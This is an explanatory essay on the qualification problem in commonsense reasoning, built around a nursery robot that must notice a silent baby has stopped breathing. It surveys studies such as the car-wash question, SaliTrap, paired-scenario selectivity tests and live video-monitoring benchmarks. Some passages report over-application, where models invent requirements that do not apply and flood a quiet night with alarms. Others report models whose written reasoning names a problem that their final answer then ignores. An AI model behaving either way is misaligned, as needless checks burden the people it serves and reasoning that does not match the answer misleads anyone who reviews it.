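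They compare many commonsense programs to calculators. A person chooses a question and supplies the relevant facts, and the program draws a conclusion that it has no use for. The person has done the hard part by choosing what to ask. If somebody asks the nursery robot whether a baby that isn't breathing is fine, a very simple program can answer correctly, but at three in the morning nobody is there to ask, so the robot has to raise the question itself.

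Brachman and Levesque suggest that people mostly follow routines and use common sense when something unusual interrupts one. A person then draws on past experience for a quick explanation or a next step, and turns to slower analysis if that fails. This plausibly describes a babysitter who hears a strange cough. It fits the silent baby less well, because a silent baby who stops breathing stays silent, so nothing interrupts the routine. A parent might notice that the baby had been quiet for longer than usual, and the robot would need a similar trigger, such as the limit on the age of its last observation. Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that earlier AI work hasn't settled when common sense should be used or how it selects the right knowledge, and they offer these as questions for a new science.

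There is recent evidence that the distinction also applies to language models. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on everyday tasks with an unstated requirement. Their title, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, suggests an example, that a person who wants to wash a car has to bring the car. Irrelevant numbers in the question often led the models to do a calculation and overlook the requirement. When the researchers reexamined some of the failures without the original framing of the task, they could often get the same models to state the requirement they had missed.

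## Unstated assumptions in language models and the robots that use them

Nobody has to enter the rule Silent → Fine into a language model. The model answers a question about a silent baby a word or so at a time, by calculating with billions of numbers that training has adjusted to predict text. Those numbers don't include a list of exceptions where a designer could look up ¬Breathing → Ab.

This helps with the blanket that nobody has linked to Ab, because a language model has very probably learned from its training text that blankets can suffocate babies. But whether that danger affects a particular answer depends on the wording of the question, on the rest of the prompt, and partly on chance, because models usually choose at random among likely words. A designer can search a rule base for a missing exception before the robot's first night, but the practical way to check a language model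 is to ask it many questions and count the mistakes.

Researchers have tested three abilities that are easy to confuse:

| Ability | The robot's information | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a conclusion | The baby is silent, and the monitor detects no breath. | Withdraw "the baby is fine". |
| Ignoring an irrelevant addition | The baby is silent and wearing red pyjamas. | Keep "the baby is fine". |
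| Raising an unmentioned assumption | The baby is silent. | Consider whether the baby is breathing. |

A model can revise a conclusion or ignore the pyjamas just by responding correctly to a fact in the prompt, but to raise the question of breathing, it has to supply a consideration that nobody mentioned. This is the hard part of the qualification problem, and a good score on the other two abilities is weak evidence that a model can do it.

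### Revising a conclusion

The best-known test of revision is defeasible natural language inference, a task that Rudinger and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise makes neither certain nor impossible, and an update. The model must classify the update as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives the example of people performing on a stage, which suggests that they have an audience. Learning that they are at a rehearsal weakens that conclusion. In another example, from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), people sitting around a table seem to be in a work meeting, but this becomes less likely when we learn that they are toddlers.

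A test item might have the premise "a baby is silent in its cot", the hypothesis "the baby is fine" and the update "the monitor has detected no breath for a minute". The correct answer is "weakens". It would also be "weakens" if the update were that the baby had taken a sedative, so the task doesn't distinguish a strong exception from a weak one, even though only the first update is a reason to wake the parents.

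Other researchers have used generics, which are sentences such as "birds fly" that people accept even though penguins don't fly. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), Leidinger and colleagues used generics to study the question in the title. A later study, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), separates pure default reasoning, which uses only the premises given, from commonsense reasoning, which also needs knowledge about the world. Inferring from the fact that John put his hand in a fire that his hand is hurt is commonsense reasoning. So is inferring that a baby who isn't breathing is not fine, unless the prompt contains that rule.

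Current models seem to be good at reasoning with defaults when the relevant conditions are supplied. *ABD* (2026) gave eleven frontier models a set of default rules with an abnormality predicate, Ab, and several small "worlds" in which some defaults fail. The models had to write a rule for Ab that accounted for the failures, and a solver checked it. The stronger models soon came close to the maximum score for valid rules, so the benchmark also had to measure more than validity. In a nursery, the equivalent task would be to find ¬Breathing → Ab from records of which silent babies were breathing and which were fine. That is a real achievement, but whoever made the records had already thought of breathing. *DERELAB* (2026) also supplied the relevant information when it tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, on inheritance problems with explicit links between classes.

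### Ignoring what doesn't matter

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar to the red pyjamas in *The Model Says Walk*. They wrote 100 short scenarios in which a person must choose between two actions, and an unstated requirement determines which is right. In one scenario, a couch is too heavy to carry, but the text doesn't mention its weight. One version adds that the couch has a light gray fabric cover. Such additions had little effect on the ten models, changing their results by at most 2.3 percentage points.

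Irrelevant numbers may distract a model more than an irrelevant color does, perhaps because they give it something to calculate. In SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 1,145 tasks that can't work, models avoided the trap less often when an item contained more figures. The items may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the figures caused the failures. A parent might write that the baby went quiet at 1:10, usually sleeps for 90 minutes and has a feed at 3:00, and then ask when to warm the bottle. A model can answer with correct arithmetic and never consider whether the baby is asleep.

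### Walking to the car wash

The car-wash question began as a social media post in February 2026, when a Mastodon user asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Li and colleagues cite a follow-up by the company Opper AI, in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. The question resembles the baby rule because the short distance, like the baby's silence, suggests an answer, and whether that answer is right depends on a condition so obvious that nobody states it.

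To find out how much the condition influences a model, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They used seven open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and calculated

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where d is the distance. A positive value means that the model favors walking. If the need for the car settled the matter, s would be negative at every distance. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if it is near. The two curves had nearly the same shape:

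s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ was negative in every model, so the need for the car moved all of them toward driving. But in six of the seven models the short distance outweighed it, and those six did not switch to driving until the car wash was between 200 meters and 3 kilometers away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but its curve had the same shape. Its preference for walking was weak everywhere, about 5 to 2 even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer to driving.

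A nursery robot that treated breathing this way would be dangerous. It would count a missing breath as evidence against "the baby is fine", but enough reassuring details, such as a peaceful face and a normal bedtime, could outweigh that evidence.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 models on a wider set of everyday questions. The models averaged 84.2% correct on the 142 prompts with a hidden requirement. When the requirement was that something be present at the destination, as with the car, the average fell to 61.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on these prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.0%.

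SaliTrap is harder. Its items include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters underwater, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A response counts as correct only if it points out that the task is impossible and doesn't supply a plan that ignores this.

| Model | Traps avoided, all items | Traps avoided, missing prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 30.3% |
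| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 9.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 6.2% |

Wu and colleagues tested candidate questions on a strong model, kept those it failed, and rewrote those that were too easy for it, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

Some responses mentioned the problem and then gave a plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the items and avoided the trap on only 27.1%. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of cases where it recognized the trap, but their formula for this figure leaves out cases where a model recognized the trap and refused. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in answers to the car-wash question. The written reasoning sometimes includes the possibility that the car is already near the car wash, but the answer doesn't take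 it into account. A parent who checked such a robot's reasoning for the word "breathing" could find it and be wrongly reassured.

### When the requirement doesn't apply

A model can also get these questions right for a poor reason. Suppose a parent writes that the baby has gone quiet and her breathing monitor has come off, and asks whether to go and look. A model that always recommends looking gives the right answer, but it would also recommend looking if only a sock had come off, and parents who followed its advice would lose sleep to unnecessary checks.

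Li and colleagues therefore wrote their 100 scenarios in pairs. Replacing "couch" with "lamp", for example, removes the requirement and reverses the right choice. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement has gone. Their measure of selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

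A perfect model scores 1. A model that always recommends looking has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so it scores 0. Each model answered every version seven times:

| Model | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

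All ten models in the study applied nonexistent requirements more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by p_A and fourth by selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters. The raters' score is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

The car-wash weakness remained. When something had to be present at the destination, the average p_A was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type of requirement. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers to these questions were correct.

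### Asking the model for its assumptions

Telling a model to list the necessary conditions before it answers produced no statistically reliable gain in selectivity in any of the four models that Li and colleagues tested. This instruction amounts to asking the model to write the long classical rule for each question. With it, GPT-5.4 was almost as likely as before to spot a real requirement, but it more often applied requirements that were absent. Li and colleagues also tried telling the models to think step by step and to break the goal into parts. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, only one produced a statistically reliable gain, a small one. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.041.

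A stronger instruction, which told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was missing, did more harm. The model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it answered as though the requirement nearly always applied.

Wu and colleagues found that both models they tested avoided substantially more traps when prompted to first check whether the task was physically feasible. But every SaliTrap item contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything would also avoid more traps. Without matching items that have no trap, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from better judgment.

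A prompt that works alone may stop working when a designer puts it into a product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a short prompt that imposes a fixed sequence of reasoning steps on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only this prompt, the model correctly recommended driving to the car wash in all 20 trials, and then in 100 out of 100. When the prompt was included in two longer ones of the kind used in commercial products, the model succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The test covered only one question and one model, but a household robot's instructions would also be long, since they would have to cover laundry and cooking as well as the baby.

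### Adding a solver

A language model can also write rules for a separate program to reason with. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, built a system that translates ordinary language into answer set programs. For the nursery, the model might write the baby rule and the cautious rule about breathing, then correct its program over several rounds using the solver's output. In tests on six benchmarks, the system outperformed those that translate problems into a monotonic logic, by significant margins on the tasks that involved defaults. Repeated correction accounted for most of the performance. A short reference guide to the programming language also worked much better than long documentation, which fits the finding about long prompts.

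The solver revises its conclusions dependably, but only using the rules it has. With a rule about breathing, it will withdraw "fine" whenever the monitor reports no breath, whatever else the prompt contains. If the model leaves out that rule, the solver correctly derives "fine" from an inadequate program and may not return an error for the model to correct. A designer can reduce this risk by writing the breathing rule by hand and letting the model propose further exceptions.

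Written safety rules are a looser kind of hybrid, in which the model reads and applies the rules itself. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested several such "constitutions" on questions about real injuries. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the desired answers 92.0% of the time when given Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and 89.7% of the time when given a constitution that Google's Gemini had written and amended. Both models are now old, but the small difference suggests that on these questions the wording of the rules mattered less than what the model had already learned.

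### Checking a robot's plan

A language model can write a sensible plan that its robot can't carry out. Ahn and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by tying the model's proposals to affordances, the actions the robot can perform in its surroundings. One simple way is to multiply two estimates, how useful an action would be and how likely the robot is to succeed at it. Suppose a blanket has covered the baby's face. To use invented numbers, lifting it off might have a usefulness of 0.9, but if the robot's gripper handles cloth badly, the chance of success might be 0.2, for a product of 0.18. Ringing the parents' bell might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.95 for success, for a product of 0.57, so the robot rings the bell.

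The calculation compares actions without testing the belief behind them. If the robot plans to fold the laundry because it assumes the baby is asleep, both estimates can be high even when the baby is in danger.

Robots now also use language models for planning and supervision. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system with two main parts. A reasoning model observes the room, decides on the steps and tracks progress, while a second model turns each step into movements. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. When the breathing signal disappears, a nursery robot would most need the ability to ask for help, but the announcement gives no scores for that ability.

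Google DeepMind's official description of the reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports significant gains on safety benchmarks but forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death. Relying on the model to notice that a baby had stopped breathing would break this condition.

An earlier benchmark in the same series has published results. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based its scenarios on American emergency-room reports and on safety standards for industrial robots. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and several smaller models:

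| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the most likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for the three large models |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Recognize the risk in a video | 27 points lower than for text with Claude Opus 4.1, and 40 points lower with GPT-5 |
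| Point only to objects that the robot's own limits allow it to handle | 38.6% to 75% of responses broke a limit |

The score of 92.3% shows that these models had the relevant knowledge, but the question gave them a strong hint by asking which injury was most likely and offering four choices. Only 6 of the 319 written scenarios involved no injury, so the test reveals little about false alarms. The video test measures them better because 193 of its 287 clips show no realistic danger.

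The failures involving the robot's own limits are more surprising, because the instructions included those limits. In one task, all three large models chose unsafe points to grasp an object, although they had been told that the gripper couldn't hold an object off-center if it would rotate.

Training can improve this. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples in which the reasoning listed every object and marked whether the rules allowed it before giving an answer. They then trained the model further with penalties for violations. The resulting model broke fewer limits than any other they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. However, they generated the training examples by the same method as the test, so it is unclear how far the improvement would extend to unfamiliar rules.

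Written questions and simulations also omit much of what happens in a room. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes static text benchmarks as useful but limited. It adds that resetting a simulation after a failure doesn't show that a robot could recover physically.

### Watching without being asked

A nursery robot has to speak up at the right moment without waiting for a question. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 videos, 277 of them synthetic. Each system received a standing task, such as watching a baby and warning of danger, and then saw and heard the video as it played. The videos contained 555 moments that called for a response, and 110 of the videos required silence throughout. The researchers tested 12 systems designed for live use, including Gemini 3.8 Live and three versions of Alibaba's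 Qwen, and also asked multiple-choice questions about the same videos.

| System | Needed responses that were correct and on time | Quiet videos with no response | Correct answers about what to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four people | 62.3% | 91.8% | 82.1% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 82.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 99.1% | 34.0% |

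Gemini was almost as good as people at choosing what to say when it was given a question and possible answers. When it watched without being asked anything, it gave the right response at the right time in only 3.4% of cases, and it produced no output in 230 of the 290 videos that called for one. Slowness explains little of this, since giving every system ten extra seconds raised its share of correct responses by at most 6 percentage points. No system responded without a mistake in more than 4.5% of the videos needing help, while people did so in 53.1%.

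Twenty-six of the videos involved infants or toddlers, with 34 moments that called for a response. JoyAI handled three of these correctly, four systems handled one each, and the other seven handled none. In a real video, a mother gives first aid to a choking child. A system called AURA responded within the required time but reported that the child was still eating and smiling.

Some of these failures may have causes other than missing common sense. The standing tasks specified what to look for, and AURA seems to have misread the picture. The low frame rate may also be part of the problem. The systems received about one frame a second, which gives only two frames per breath for a baby who breathes 30 times a minute. Both frames could show the chest at the same height, so a breathing baby would look perfectly still. A designer who wants the robot to check whether a baby is breathing must first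 make sure that its camera can detect it.

Hong and colleagues found that reminders helped some systems. Repeating the task every five seconds raised Gemini's share of correct responses from 3.4% to 20.5%, but it also raised unwanted responses from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute of required silence. At the higher rate, the system would interrupt a quiet ten-hour night about 3,100 times. Much of the reminders' effect was to make the system speak more, just as the prompts made models apply requirements that were absent.

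### Has scale solved the problem?

One view is that larger and better-trained models have largely solved the qualification problem in practice. On the paired scenarios, the five strongest models missed a real requirement at most 4% of the time without being given a list of requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the human raters. Stronger models also did better on SaliTrap, and the large models in Jindal and colleagues' tests generally recognized dangers better than the small ones. No hand-built set of rules comes close to covering subjects as varied as couches, prescriptions, tire shops and pills.

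The opposing view is that scale has changed the problem from missing rules to unreliable recall. When Wu and colleagues reexamined failures by four models, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time when told about the trap or asked about the underlying fact by itself. This supports the view less than it seems to, because they chose only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem and complied anyway, so it isn't surprising that it could mention the problem again. The experiment didn't cover responses that never mentioned the problem, where the model might lack the knowledge.

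Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested in both studies, avoided 44.5% of the traps in SaliTrap but chose correctly in nearly every paired scenario with a real requirement. Selection explains some of the difference, since SaliTrap keeps the questions that a strong model failed. The format probably matters too, because the paired scenarios ask for a choice between two named actions, one of which is always right. Listing "go and look at the baby" as an option already hints at the unstated assumption.

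On balance, the second view describes the remaining failures better, though "unreliable recall" explains only some of them, because models also apply requirements that don't exist. Scaling up models has greatly reduced the number of exceptions people must write down, but there is still no way to tell, before a model answers, whether it will use the exception that matters.

How serious this is depends on the job. A model that gets a perfect score on 100 independent scenarios could still have a true error rate of about 3%. That would be excellent for advice about errands, but a monitor with the same error rate could miss 3 of every 100 babies who stopped breathing.
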